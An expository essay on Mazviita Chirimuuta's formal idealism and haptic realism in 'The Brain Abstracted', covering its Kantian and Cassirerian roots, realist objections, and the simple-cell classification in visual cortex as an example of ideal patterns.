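# Mazviita Chirimuuta's Formal Idealism in "The Brain Abstracted"

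## The problem of brain complexity and the debt to Kant and Cassirer

Formal idealism is the view that the simple forms and regularities in scientific models do not exist independently of the scientific work that produced them. In *The Brain Abstracted*, Mazviita Chirimuuta (2024) defends this view for neuroscience, where researchers describe the activity of the brain, a very intricate organ, with short equations and a limited number of cell types. She contrasts it with formal realism, the view that such forms already exist in nature and scientists discover them. The name "formal idealism" comes from Immanuel Kant, who used it for his own philosophy in the 1780s.

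Chirimuuta trained as a vision scientist, received her doctorate from Cambridge in 2004, and is now a senior lecturer in philosophy at the University of Edinburgh. For part of her doctoral work, she tested whether a model that treated neurons in the visual cortex as filters could predict how people respond to ordinary black-and-white photographs. The results were mixed, and she was puzzled that such a drastic simplification could work at all. Her book, published by MIT Press, won the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2024 Nayef Al-Rodhan International Prize in Transdisciplinary Philosophy, worth £20,000 (University of Edinburgh, 2024). It also won the Lakatos Award for philosophy of science in June 2025. LSE's *Mazviita Chirimuuta wins the 2025 Lakatos Award!* (2025) quotes a selector who found in the book a "novel, very attractive general philosophy of science" as well as detailed case studies.

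### The argument from complexity

Chirimuuta begins with the number and variety of the brain's parts. The human brain has about 85 billion neurons and roughly as many glia, the other main class of brain cell. The retina alone may contain 100 to 150 types of neuron. Each cortical neuron connects with around 10,000 other cells, and biologists have found 2,000 to 3,000 kinds of protein at a single synapse, the junction between two neurons.

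The number of neurons is the smallest part of the brain's complexity. A grain of salt also has more atoms than anyone could count, but they are of two kinds and sit in a regular lattice. Neurons differ from one another, and what each one does depends on what the others are doing. A brain is also never in exactly the same state twice, so an experimenter who presents the same stimulus many times gets a different response on each trial, and normally averages the differences away as noise. The parts of a brain also have intricate parts of their own, unlike the parts of a clockwork toy, which are plain pieces of metal.

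Chirimuuta proposes to treat the brain as infinitely complex for the purposes of her study, because she considers this more realistic than hoping it is approximately simple. No scientist or community of scientists could hold all of that complexity in mind, so anyone who wants a theory that people can understand has to leave things out or change them.

Philosophers of science distinguish abstraction from idealization. Abstraction is leaving details of the target out of a representation, as when a physicist ignores air resistance in describing a falling body. Idealization is representing the target in a way known to be false, usually to make it simpler, as when a geneticist posits an infinite breeding population. Chirimuuta adds that using mathematics involves abstraction even when the modeller omits no force or variable. She borrows the point from Henri Bergson, who noted that to count fifty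 sheep, one has to ignore the differences by which the shepherd tells them apart.

Galileo took mathematics to be the language of nature itself, so on his view a simple law is simple because nature is. In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem held that scientists prefer simpler formulas because their minds are weak. Chirimuuta sides with Duhem. If people can only think with simple models, they will end up with simple models whatever the brain is like, so a successful model's simplicity is not evidence that the brain is simple.

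She finds the opposite inference in a major neuroscience textbook. Abbott, Fusi and Miller first recommend simple models because they help people to think clearly, and then close with a remark adapted from Picasso, that modelling is a lie that reveals the truth. Their first point is about human psychology and does not support the second. Someone might still cite the technology that simple theories have made possible as evidence of a hidden simplicity. Chirimuuta answers that a simple description is good for controlling a thing because it keeps only the details relevant to control, which need not include anything essential. These arguments remove a reason for believing in a hidden simplicity, but they do not yet prove that there is none.

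### Scientific realism and formal realism

Chirimuuta argues against scientific realism, the view that the best-confirmed theories are approximately true descriptions of a mind-independent world. She uses Stathis Psillos's statement of it, which combines a claim about the world (it has a definite structure of its own), a claim about language (we should read theories literally, as true or false of that structure) and a claim about knowledge (theories that predict well are approximately true, so the things they posit exist). A realist about nuclear physics, for example, believes that protons and neutrons exist whether or not there are any physicists.

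Debates over realism have often concerned unobservable things, but Chirimuuta (2022), in *Reorienting Realism*, wants the debate to cover large, observable things too, including brains. Computational neuroscientists represent brain activity as a series of state transitions, and Chirimuuta asks whether that series exists in the tissue. A formal realist supposes that it does, and that the model and the brain share a structure (mathematically, a homomorphism). A formal idealist holds that brain activity is vastly more complicated than the model and that the model is an acceptable simplification of it. Chirimuuta argues that modellers do not simply invent the structures but contribute something to them that nobody can subtract afterwards, because they had to decide how to simplify, and they decided partly on the basis of predictive accuracy, ease of calculation and the technology they had in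 view.

### Form and matter from Aristotle to Kant

The word "form" goes back to Aristotle, who held that every natural substance is a composite of form and matter, a doctrine called hylomorphism. Water and nutrients pass through a pine tree for decades, for example, but it remains a pine because its form organises whatever matter it has at the time. The form is in the tree whether or not anyone observes it, and it makes the tree a bounded thing that people can come to know. In this sense, Aristotle was a formal realist. Chirimuuta, following the philosopher Marjorie Grene, thinks that his view suited a world of fixed beings but not one in which living things keep changing.

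Kant kept the distinction between matter and form but attributed form to the knower. The senses supply the matter, a stream of sensation with no definite objects in it. The mind gives this matter form by arranging it in space and time and bringing it under concepts such as cause and substance. People therefore know objects as they appear under these conditions, not as things in themselves, apart from any relation to a human knower. Kant named the doctrine transcendental idealism, and early readers confused it with the idealism of George Berkeley, for whom nothing exists except minds and their sensations. In a footnote to the *Critique of Pure Reason* (B519n), Kant offered the name "formal idealism" to distinguish the two. Unlike Berkeley, he was making a claim about the form that objects have for us rather than about what exists, and he did not deny that something outside the mind supplies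 the matter.

Scholars have long disputed what things in themselves are supposed to be. Chirimuuta draws on the reading that Lucy Allais gives in *Manifest Reality* (2015), which is more modest than the view that they make up a second world behind the visible one. Allais's model is colour. If colour is a relation, the red of a tomato depends on both the tomato's surface and the kind of eyes that look at it, though the tomato is real. Chirimuuta extends this to all the properties that scientists find in a thing, which it has in relation to people and their instruments. A thing in itself is then the same ordinary thing, considered as having only properties unrelated to any knower. Since nobody can have empirical knowledge of a thing unless it affects them or bears some relation to them, she regards the idea of empirical knowledge of things in themselves as incoherent.

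Kant also broke with Leibniz over why scientists look for unity. According to Leibniz, God chose the world that is "simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena", so an investigator who prefers the simpler law has some assurance of being right, and human science at its best approximates divine thought. Kant gave up that assurance. He wrote that when physicists try to trace many forces back to a few, they answer a demand of reason to bring about as much unity as possible (A649/B677). They have to proceed as though nature has such unity, but they cannot cite God's plan as a reason to expect it.

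Chirimuuta thinks that present-day philosophers who treat simplicity as a mark of truth have kept Leibniz's confidence without the theology that justified it. Einstein offered a non-theological justification in 1934, when he wrote that experience up to then entitled physicists to believe that nature realises the ideal of mathematical simplicity. Chirimuuta replies that other scientists, especially outside physics, have had the opposite experience. Her reply seems fair for biology, but it doesn't refute Einstein's claim about physics.

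Chirimuuta uses colour constancy to illustrate how a mind gives form to sensation. A book in dappled light sends the eye a stimulus that varies from patch to patch and from moment to moment, yet the viewer sees one book of one colour. She thinks that scientists do something comparable with unstable data, but she warns that the example misleads in one respect. Common sense assumes that a stable book was there all along and that vision recovers it, and carrying that assumption over to science would mean assuming formal realism. The pattern scientists have at the end of an investigation may be regular because of their work on the data, with no equally regular pattern behind it. Given this warning, the analogy illustrates vividly how stability can come out of flux but offers little support as an argument, because in the familiar case the stability was also out there.

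### Where Chirimuuta leaves Kant

Chirimuuta describes her use of Kant as an appropriation and says she is not attempting historical scholarship. She calls her wider position haptic realism because she compares scientific inquiry to active touch. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, she describes this position as only "loosely Kantian in inspiration".

Chirimuuta departs most from Kant in the number of forms she allows. Kant took Newtonian mechanics to be the right physics for nature as human beings must experience it. The philosopher Ernst Cassirer observed that physics after 1900 made this view hard to maintain. Chirimuuta allows many scientific perspectives on one object, none of them final. For example, neurobiologists who want to treat memory loss and researchers who want to build artificial agents will give incompatible accounts of the hippocampus, a brain region involved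 in memory, but on her view neither account invalidates the other.

This alters the doctrine more than the borrowed name suggests. Kant could count knowledge under his forms as objective because the forms were the same for every human being. Forms that vary with the purposes of research need some other check. Chirimuuta finds it in the failure of most simplifications, since whether one works depends on the target system as well as on what the scientists want. She denies that scientists impose order on a formless world, and she agrees with Maurice Merleau-Ponty that if everything really depended on everything else, there could be no laws and no science.

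Her claim is also narrower than Kant's. She offers it as an account of exact scientific knowledge and does not consider it conclusive about knowledge in general, because it presupposes a deep division between the human knower and the known world. She grants that this division is a valid worry about transcendental idealism, but answers that science proceeds as if the division existed. Even within science, she expects the account to need adjusting for cosmology and palaeobiology, where researchers cannot intervene on what they study.

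### Cassirer and the dispute with Steven French

Chirimuuta comes close to Cassirer (1874–1945) in letting the forms of knowledge vary. Cassirer was a neo-Kantian who wanted to keep Kant's approach while allowing these forms to change as science did. In a 1910 book he remarked how odd it was that scientific theorists set out to describe reality but begin by turning away from it and putting number and magnitude in its place. He generalized the point in the third volume of *The Philosophy of Symbolic Forms* (1929), arguing that people apprehend reality only through symbolic forms, such as those of language, myth and science, which both reveal and hide it. He understood the wish to get behind the symbols to being itself, but concluded, in words Chirimuuta quotes, that for philosophy the "paradise of immediacy is closed".

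Chirimuuta's main debt to Cassirer is a view about truth. On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches reality. If people reach reality only through symbolic forms, they can never compare a theory with unmediated reality, and Chirimuuta concludes that such a match is the wrong thing to ask of science. A realist will object that truth may consist in a match that nobody can check. Chirimuuta does not answer this directly, because she makes the rejection of immediacy an axiom of her study and hopes that the case studies will vindicate it. She disagrees with Cassirer about the purpose of science, which she thinks is to describe things in order to manipulate and control them.

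Structural realists claim Cassirer as an ancestor too. They say we should believe what good theories imply about structure, such as the equations for light that scientists have kept through several theories of what light is, and withhold belief about the underlying objects. Steven French defends a stronger version, ontic structural realism, in which there are fundamentally no objects, only laws and symmetries. In a footnote, Chirimuuta accuses him of picking the parts of Cassirer he likes. Cassirer was not a formal realist. Idealists can use the theory of knowledge to decide what exists, because they hold that an object is always an object for some knower. French does the same, but he holds that structure exists independently of knowers. Chirimuuta says this use of the theory of knowledge is unprincipled without some sort of idealism.

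French was writing before she made the charge, but he did explain why he drew on Cassirer. In *A Neo-Kantian Approach to the Standard Model*, French (2019) says he is attracted by two features of Cassirer's work on quantum theory, the turn away from objects and the prominence of high-level principles such as symmetry, which suits the later Standard Model of particle physics. Cassirer pictured principles, laws and measurement outcomes as a "Parmenidean sphere", in which each informs the others and none ranks above the rest. In *Structural Realism and the Standard Model*, a chapter from the same year, French argues that a realist who thinks carefully about the symmetries of the Standard Model will arrive at a structural realism of this Parmenidean kind. He therefore bases his case for realism on physics and takes the framework from Cassirer, which is legitimate provided the physics supports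 the realism.

French's argument against objects is doubtful at the point Chirimuuta criticizes. According to a review of his 2014 book, *The Structure of the World*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quantum physics leaves open whether particles are individuals, and French eliminates the particles because he prefers an account of the world in which that question cannot arise. The reviewer replies that philosophers do not generally infer from an open question about a thing that the thing does not exist, and that French himself accepts open questions about properties and laws. French seems to take the step from what people can know to what there is, and the reviewer faults his argument without relying on Kant. Chirimuuta's footnote has less force against structural realism in general, since John Worrall, who revived the position in the 1980s, stays agnostic about objects and does not need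 that step.

### How far complexity carries the argument

Kant's case for idealism did not depend on the world being complicated. If he was right, people could not know things in themselves even in a world of three identical billiard balls. Chirimuuta starts from complexity, and her argument partly succeeds. After it, a neuroscientist who believes that a simple model mirrors a simple structure in the brain needs some evidence for this beyond the model's success.

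But a realist can accept that the world is complex. As Chirimuuta acknowledges, Nancy Cartwright is a realist who thinks the world is "dappled" and expects accurate representations of it to be dappled as well. Haueis (2026) reports in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted* that Zoe Drayson has raised a related objection to the book.

Realists can also reply that a model can leave things out without getting them wrong, just as a map without footpaths may still put the rivers in the right place. The large-scale behaviour of many physical systems hardly depends on their small-scale details, and the neuroscientist Nima Dehghani has claimed the same for networks of neurons. If he is right, some models of large-scale activity may be simple because the activity is simple at that scale. Chirimuuta answers that physical systems consist of uniform components only a few levels down, while living ones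 do not, and that the cortex has no unambiguous hierarchy of levels by which to separate the large scale from the small. This is a good reason for caution about Dehghani's claim, but it is an empirical one, and how much the small-scale details matter could differ from one circuit to another.

A further question is where Chirimuuta gets the premise that the brain is complex, since the figures for neurons and proteins are scientific results that depend on categories which, on her view, scientists helped to shape. She partly answers this by saying that anyone who looks at living things can see how changeable they are, without a sophisticated theory. One could add that if scientific categories smooth over differences, counts made with them probably understate the variety. I think the premise survives, but as a rough judgement rather than a measurement of the brain in itself.

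Chirimuuta's stronger consideration, on page 30 of the book, is that the brain does not come with a catalogue of its cell types or levels of organisation, and biologists can justify several ways of drawing one up. She gives this indeterminacy as her reason for moving from formal realism to formal idealism. But a realist may answer that the brain has many real structures at once, that each catalogue records some of them, and that human interests only determine which ones get recorded. To rule out that answer, she needs the premise she developed from Allais's reading of Kant, that people know things empirically only in their relations to knowers. That premise does not depend on complexity, since if it is true of a brain it is also true of a grain of salt. It is also disputable, because someone who learns about a thing through its effects may still learn something about what the thing is like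 without them.

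## Formal idealism and haptic realism compared

Chirimuuta pairs formal idealism with a broader doctrine, haptic realism. It holds that scientists know a real world only by interacting with it, as people do through touch, and never as it is apart from that interaction. Nobody can feel an object without touching it, and contact alters both the object and the hand, if only slightly. What people feel also depends on what they are trying to do. In Chirimuuta's example, people handle a peach one way to pick it and another way to test whether it is ripe, and they learn different things each time. She compares scientific models to hands because people use hands both to sense things and to change them.

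### From colour vision to touch

Haptic realism grew out of perspectivism, roughly the view that scientific knowledge always comes from some human point of view. Philosophers have no agreed definition of perspectivism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, but a visual metaphor is central to it. In 2006, Ronald Giere compared science with colour vision. He thought that colour depends partly on the perceiver, as in Allais's later example of the tomato, and that scientific knowledge depends similarly on scientists' practices and concepts.

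In 2016, Chirimuuta argued that touch is a better model for knowledge than vision, the sense perspectivists had chosen. A view is partial and may reflect the viewer's interests, but looking at a thing seems to have no effect on it, which encourages what John Dewey called the spectator ideal of knowledge. Touch obviously involves contact, and nobody takes that contact as a reason to doubt that the thing is real. Chirimuuta wrote that touch reveals a reality outside the skin "in virtue of and not in spite of its interactive and interested nature" (quoted in Röck, *Haptic Realism and Indigenous Ways of Knowing*).

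By 2023, Chirimuuta had worked the idea out for neuroscience. Many discussions of perspectives stress that a complex system has too many parts and properties for any one model to cover. She gives more weight to the fact that the brain keeps changing. Exact science needs fixed targets, so neuroscientists have to stabilise what they study before they describe it. She uses "interaction" to mean both the physical preparation of objects in a laboratory and the mental work of devising concepts that simplify them usefully.

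In the 2024 book, Chirimuuta adds that haptic realism can be read as a kind of transcendental idealism. In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Figdor places the book's metaphysics between "pure constructivism" and "standard scientific realism", but much closer to constructivism. That may surprise readers who start from the metaphor of touch, since touch seems to put people in direct contact with things.

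### What each doctrine is about

Haptic realism is an account of how scientists gain knowledge. It includes a minimal realism, since there has to be something beyond the scientist to interact with. Formal idealism is about the status of the forms in the resulting models. Suppose that a researcher cuts a slice of brain tissue, keeps it alive in a dish, stimulates it and fits a smooth curve to the responses. A haptic realist will point out that the cutting, the dish and the stimulation helped to produce what the researcher measured. A formal idealist will claim that the curve's simple form did not exist in the tissue independently of the experiment and the analysis. Haueis draws much the same distinction, describing haptic realism as a view about how people learn about the brain and formal idealism as a warning against treating the patterns in models as real in their own right.

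Someone could accept that scientists learn by intervening and still reject formal idealism. Ian Hacking argued in the 1980s that physicists have their best reason to believe in electrons when they can use electrons to affect something else. He took intervention to support realism about the things scientists manipulate.

The doctrines also differ in scope. Cosmology is a difficult case for haptic realism, and Chirimuuta mentions it as a possible exception to her claim that most physical science is connected, at least indirectly, with practical applications. But cosmologists have to simplify too, so formal idealism can apply to their models without adjustment. Chirimuuta also extends formal idealism to ecology and to the sciences of climate and geological formations. Haptic realism suits other cases better. Röck proposes that it could help to explain indigenous knowledge of local ecosystems,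 which people gain by living and working in them. Where that knowledge involves no scientific model, formal idealism does not apply, because it concerns the forms in scientific models.

Chirimuuta nevertheless presents formal idealism and haptic realism as one position because she counts simplifying as part of scientists' interaction with what they study. Scientists work on something real, and the forms in their models depend on that work. Formal idealism alone could sound like the claim that scientists make things up, while haptic realism alone could suggest that they feel their way to shapes that were already there. Touch is an awkward metaphor for ruling out this second reading, because people often use touch to discover existing shapes. Someone who picks up a wooden cube in the dark, for example, discovers corners that it already had.

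Another of her comparisons fits the combination better. She calls science "a project of domestication" (p. 52), in which people alter wild things so that they can know and use them. A dairy cow is a real animal that owes its present form partly to breeders, though they could not have given it any form they liked. Laboratories also contain animals bred to make certain causes and effects easier to see than in their wild relatives. Chirimuuta puts conceptual constructions, which stand in for natural systems too opaque to study directly, in the same category of artefacts.

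A breeder changes the animal, which then has its new traits whatever anyone thinks about it, whereas a modeller who averages away the differences between neurons changes only the description. A formal realist can therefore accept everything Chirimuuta says about bred animals and tissue in dishes, and add that a good model correctly describes the altered object. So the case for formal idealism depends mainly on the conceptual side of the interaction.

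Chirimuuta considerably limits her idealism by denying that scientists impose order on a formless world. She writes on page 48 that acquiring knowledge is "as much about structuring as it is about the detection of structures". She also finds useful the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's idea that complex systems, such as the weather, lie between randomness and order, with patterns that never repeat exactly. If there is some order to detect, then her claim must be that scientists partly create the neat, exactly repeatable version of it in their models.

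The target also constrains which simplifications work, so she describes reality as what pushes back against human agency. She herself raises the objection that her realism may be too weak to deserve the name if reality is only something "out there" that influences people's concepts but that nobody can conceptualise or know. In reply, she points to recent philosophers of natural kinds such as Thomas Reydon, who thinks that nature and people create kinds together. This shows that others hold similar views, but it does not explain how people can know that something is pushing back without knowing anything about what it is.

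### Active knowledge and the dispute with Massimi

Philosophers usually set scientific realism against empiricism, the view that we should believe only what a theory implies about observable things. Chirimuuta thinks both sides mistakenly picture science as absorbing facts, though they disagree about whether those facts include unobservable ones. On both views, knowledge is best when the knower is most passive, so that the data or the hidden reality alone shapes the theory. She therefore adds a third axis to the debate, on which she emphasises the knower's activity.

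This helps her with a puzzle about idealization. Several philosophers of science, including Robert Batterman and Angela Potochnik, have argued that some models succeed because of their distortions rather than despite them. It is hard to see why a deliberate falsehood would help a modeller who aims to mirror the world. Its usefulness is easier to understand if the modeller wants a compromise between the natural system, the limits of human thought and some practical purpose.

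Chirimuuta's picture of empiricism is not entirely fair. Bas van Fraassen, the best-known recent empiricist, called his position "constructive" because he thinks scientists construct models rather than discover the truth about unobservable things. But he judges the finished theory by whether it agrees with the observable facts, and at that stage the scientist's activity does not affect what counts as success. Chirimuuta disagrees with him on this narrower point.

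She also disagrees with a fellow perspectivist, Michela Massimi, whose perspectival realism treats scientific knowledge as bound to a human situation but still as a "window on reality". Massimi worries that Giere's version has extreme consequences, namely that there would be no facts independent of a perspective and all properties would be relational. Chirimuuta is willing to accept them. She thinks they sound strange to people who have classical physics in mind but are obvious in neuroscience, where brains change with an animal's experience in the laboratory and neurons behave differently in a dish. She objects to the window metaphor because an ideal window is transparent, so someone looking through it can forget it is there.

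The facts about brains do not quite establish Chirimuuta's conclusion that no such facts are perspective-independent. A patient's blood pressure may rise when a doctor measures it, but the patient also had a blood pressure at home that morning. Chirimuuta could answer that the morning reading would have depended on circumstances too, such as whether the patient had just climbed the stairs. That would make blood pressure relational without making it relative to doctors. Similarly, everything a brain does may depend on its surroundings, even though scientists are rarely among them. Chirimuuta therefore needs the further claim that people can state facts about the brain only by using concepts they have shaped for their own purposes.

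Chirimuuta does not ask neuroscientists to adopt her view. Hasok Chang, another pragmatically minded philosopher of science, hopes that scientists will do better if they give up the ideal of knowing a human-independent world. Chirimuuta suspects that the ideal may help them by giving them focus and conviction and leading them to look for more stable regularities. She is mainly concerned with how philosophers and the public should interpret the results. In the book's preface, though, she admits that she often becomes prescriptive when warning people against overestimating how well they comprehend nature.

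### The miracle argument

The best-known argument for realism, from Hilary Putnam, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Chirimuuta replies that this begs the question, because it relies on a connection between practical success and knowledge of a mind-independent world, which is what she and the realist disagree about. Her own explanation of success builds on her point that simple descriptions are good for control. She thinks a technology works when people find an adequate fit between the processes in a system and their own limited abilities.

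The charge that realists beg the question is less convincing than Chirimuuta's alternative explanation of success. A realist need only assume that truth is the best available explanation of success, not that it is the only possible one. Chirimuuta's account also leaves open why some simplifications fit and most do not. The realist can answer that the successful ones identify the causes that matter and leave out those that don't. Chirimuuta comes close to this view when she writes that scientists shape their objects with a view to "isolating the causal dependencies" most relevant to human ambitions.

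The realist thinks that the details left out of a good model are irrelevant in an absolute sense. Chirimuuta sees no good scientific grounds for this, because the more researchers investigate the brain, the more interactions they find that could affect any given phenomenon. She concludes that relevance depends on the aims of the research. This is plausible but not conclusive. If a drug prevents seizures by blocking a certain ion channel, people's interest in seizures explains why they looked at that channel, but not why blocking it works.

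### Objections from Drayson and Constantinou

In a 2026 symposium on the book in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, Zoe Drayson replies to Chirimuuta's argument that the brain is too complex and irregular for simple models to be true. Haueis reports that Drayson thinks a realist can accept "highly convoluted theories and irregular models" as long as they provide knowledge of the mind-independent world.

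In her 2023 account, Chirimuuta gives a reason to think that convoluted theories would not solve the problem. She follows Paul Teller, who argues that no usable set of concepts can capture all of nature's complexity with maximal precision. A classification can become more accurate only by becoming vaguer. But this trade-off may help Drayson. A vague statement can be true without qualification, as when someone says that a hill is about 300 metres high, and a realist may be content with many such truths. Drayson's objection therefore seems right about complexity taken alone. Chirimuuta would have to show that neuroscientific models misdescribe the brain, not just that they describe it roughly.

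Neuroscientists already use convoluted models, such as artificial neural networks, as proxies for networks in the brain. Röck notes Chirimuuta's worry that models simple enough to understand predict poorly, while machine learning predicts well but does not let people understand the process. Chirimuuta regards every computational model as an idealization of a physical system, and this includes artificial neural networks, which a realist might hope escape the limits of human thought.

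Drayson's other objection concerns the practical side of haptic realism. She grants that scientists may acquire knowledge through interaction guided by practical goals, but says this belongs to the context of discovery, the process by which people arrive at a theory. How scientists arrive at a theory does not count against a realist interpretation of its status, which belongs to the context of justification. For instance, a company may survey the seabed only to find oil and still get the depths right.

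Chirimuuta can partly answer Drayson with her point about stabilisation. Neuroscientists still intervene when they test a model, so the evidence that justifies it often comes from prepared tissue or trained animals. This limits what they can conclude about brains elsewhere, but it does not show that facts about the prepared tissue are mind-dependent. Her better answer is that scientists have knowledge of the brain to the extent that they reach a compromise between its complexity and their own capacities that lets them solve problems and advance their research. If she is right, practical goals are part of the standard by which scientists judge a theory, and Drayson cannot confine those goals to discovery. Drayson can reject that standard, but then the dispute is about whether a theory has to match the world or only work well enough for people's purposes, and neither the history of an experiment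 nor the complexity of the brain will settle it.

Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues question whether Chirimuuta can stay as neutral about metaphysics as she wants to. In the PhilPeople abstract of their paper *Do all brains have neurons?*, they observe that causal notions such as construction feature heavily in haptic realism. "Interaction" is also a causal notion. Haueis reports their argument as a dilemma about whether these causal relations are mind-dependent. If they are not, Chirimuuta seems to know something about the world as it is independently of people, namely that brains and scientists affect each other. If they are, reality's "pushing back" is also partly a human construction, and it is less clear how it can restrain the other constructions. F. H. Jacobi made a similar complaint about Kant in the 1780s, asking how things in themselves could affect the senses if causation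 applies only to appearances.

Chirimuuta's best option is probably to say that causal claims, like other scientific claims, describe things in relation to people. A researcher who expects a neuron to fire but sees it stay silent meets resistance within experience, and doesn't need a theory of things in themselves to notice it. This reply keeps her position consistent, but it weakens the "realism" in "haptic realism", because she could no longer cite interaction as evidence about a world outside all human relations. It is also hard to reconcile with Röck's reading, on which Chirimuuta takes the metaphysical position that reality consists of constantly changing processes and has no "ready-made" objects.

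Constantinou and colleagues also see a tension in how Chirimuuta talks about neurons. In one sense she thinks the brain literally contains them, and in another she counts them as ideal patterns. Ideal patterns are her term for regularities shaped jointly by the system studied and by the scientists' experiments, data processing and choices. Her 2023 discussion of cell types suggests a way to separate the two senses. No two Purkinje cells, large branching neurons in the cerebellum, are exactly alike, and an anatomist who classes them together has to overstate their similarity. Brains contain the individual cells seen under the microscope, but not the standard Purkinje cell, which is an idealization.

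This works well for types of neuron but less well for the category "neuron" itself. In the late nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal examined nervous tissue with the same staining method, but Golgi concluded that it was a continuous network and Cajal that it consisted of separate cells. Cajal's view won, and in the 1950s electron microscopy showed the gaps between cells. Researchers had to cut and stain tissue to settle the question, as a haptic realist would expect, but the staining does not seem to have created the gaps. If Chirimuuta agrees, she accepts that scientists found at least one structure in the brain that they did not help to form. If she disagrees, she needs to explain what she means by saying that brains literally have neurons.

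## How an experiment produces an ideal pattern

Chirimuuta's main example of an ideal pattern, in chapter 5, is the "simple cell". Simple cells are neurons that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. She puts "simple" in quotation marks because she thinks these cells are simple only when researchers investigate them in a certain way.

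### Receptive fields and the linear model

A neuron's receptive field describes which patterns of light, in which part of the visual field, change its firing. Physiologists had already found circular receptive fields in the retina and in the thalamus, which relays signals from the retina to V1. Light in the centre of such a field excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way round. In V1, Hubel and Wiesel found elongated fields made up of parallel strips, first in cats (1962) and then in monkeys (1968). Light in an ON strip excited the cell and light in an OFF strip inhibited it.

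Hubel and Wiesel called a cell simple if its ON and OFF regions were separate, more light within a region had a greater effect, and they could predict the cell's response to a new shape from a map of the regions. Complex cells lacked at least one of these features. A typical complex cell responded to a bar at a particular angle wherever the bar fell in its receptive field.

*Mapping receptive fields in primary visual cortex* (Ringach, 2004) recounts that Hubel and Wiesel also introduced the idea of a hierarchy, in which more intricate fields are built from simpler ones. A row of thalamic cells with circular fields would feed one simple cell, and several simple cells would feed one complex cell. Hubel and Wiesel called this proposal tentative and warned against taking it literally.

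In 1978, Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst explained the features of simple cells by linear summation. The cell adds up the light in its ON region, subtracts the light in its OFF region and fires at a rate proportional to the result, except that it cannot fire below zero:

firing rate = max(0, ON light − OFF light)

Suppose each spot of light adds 10 spikes per second if it falls in the ON region and subtracts 10 if it falls in the OFF region. Three spots in the ON region and one in the OFF region give 30 − 10 = 20 spikes per second. One spot in the ON region and three in the OFF region give 10 − 30 = −20, so the cell stays silent. If a cell works like this, researchers can test it with one spot or bar at a time and calculate its response to any picture. They can't do this if the effect of one spot depends on what else is in the picture.

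### From brain activity to model

Chirimuuta describes five successive stages: brain activity in the wild, brain activity in the lab, a data set, an ideal pattern and an explanatory model. In the wild, a cat's visual cortex is active while the cat moves, shifts its attention and looks at cluttered scenes. Hubel and Wiesel anaesthetised their animals, which removed behaviour and attention as sources of variation. They cited Hubel's earlier recordings from awake cats, which had shown no qualitative difference from recordings under anaesthesia. Anaesthesia does, however, suppress spontaneous activity in the cortex.

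Hubel and Wiesel also used spots and bars as stimuli. Cortical neurons adapt to the kind of images an animal has been seeing, and they respond more simply when the images are simple. A single bar also leaves neurons tuned to other patterns mostly inactive, whereas in a natural scene those neurons would alter the response of the cell under study. Chirimuuta quotes the physiologists Masland and Martin, who wrote in 2007 that "sensory systems are only linear when the experimenter forces them to be so". She does not suggest that Hubel and Wiesel set out to make the responses linear. Anyone trying to run a well-controlled experiment would have made similar choices.

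Physiologists turned brain activity into a data set by recording one neuron at a time. An electrode beside a single cell gives no information about that cell's interactions with others, so the physiologist has to treat everything it records as either a response to the stimulus or noise. They also moved the electrode around until they found a cell that responded strongly to light. Papers from this period reported on a few hundred cells at most, whereas V1 in an adult human has about 140 million.

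Researchers then processed the data by averaging each cell's responses and sorting the cells into types. If a cell fired 12, 18 and 30 spikes on three showings of the same bar, they recorded 20 and ignored the differences. The result is the ideal pattern, a tidy map of ON and OFF regions that defines the simple cell. V1 contained cells before anyone studied it, but Chirimuuta argues that the simple cell's profile did not exist until researchers set up the experiment, took the measurements and processed the data. Finally, modellers interpret the pattern as a computation that the cell performs on its inputs, and leave out the biology that keeps the cell alive.

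Models in turn influence the earlier stages. A small set of spots and bars is enough to characterise a cell only if the cell is roughly linear, so researchers who believe cells are linear have a reason to use stimuli that make them behave more linearly. Chirimuuta finds another example in the 1962 paper. Mapping with small spots did not work for complex cells, so Hubel and Wiesel had to look for effective stimuli by trial and error, and they worried about misjudging how complex the best stimulus was. They were encouraged that their hierarchy could explain complex fields as combinations of simple ones.

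### How one ratio makes two classes

Later researchers used a numerical measure to tell simple cells from complex ones. They showed the animal a grating, a pattern of light and dark bars, that drifted across the cell's receptive field. A simple cell fires in bursts as the bars pass, while a complex cell fires more steadily. F0 is the cell's average firing rate during the stimulus, usually with its spontaneous activity subtracted. F1 is how far the firing rate rises and falls above and below its average at the frequency with which the bars pass. If a cell's rate varies smoothly between 15 and 25 spikes per second, F0 is 20, F1 is 5 and the ratio F1/F0 is 0.25. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* follows the usual convention that a cell is simple if the ratio is above 1 and complex if it is below 1.

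Getting this number takes several decisions. For example, *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* averaged each cell's firing over one cycle of the grating, subtracted its spontaneous activity and used the bar width that gave the largest response. It left out cells whose peak response was below 3 spikes per second. The remaining cells formed two clusters with a gap at 1.

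Many researchers took such clusters as proof that V1 contains two kinds of cell. In 2002, Mechler and Ringach argued that the ratio can produce two clusters from a single continuous population. One can see how with a simple threshold model like the one in *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity*. Suppose that the grating makes the voltage inside every cell swing 10 units above and below its mean, and that a cell fires in proportion to how far its voltage exceeds a threshold. The cells differ only in their mean voltage:

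| Mean voltage relative to threshold | F1/F0 |
|---|---|
| 40 above | 0.25 |
| 30 above | 0.33 |
| 20 above | 0.50 |
| 10 above | 1.00 |
| At threshold | 1.57 |
| 5 below | 1.79 |

The ratio changes by only 0.25 between 40 and 20 units above the threshold, but by more than 1 over the next 20 units. It cannot exceed 2. Cells spread evenly along the voltage scale will therefore cluster at low ratios and, to a lesser extent, at high ones, with the fewest around 1.

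Mata and Ringach (2005), in *Spatial Overlap of ON and OFF Subregions*, report that Priebe and colleagues confirmed this explanation in 2004, though they also cite a dissenting view. In the detailed simulation described in *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, the cells also form two clusters when the ratio is calculated from their spikes but only one when it is calculated from their voltages.

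### Phenomena, real patterns and ideal patterns

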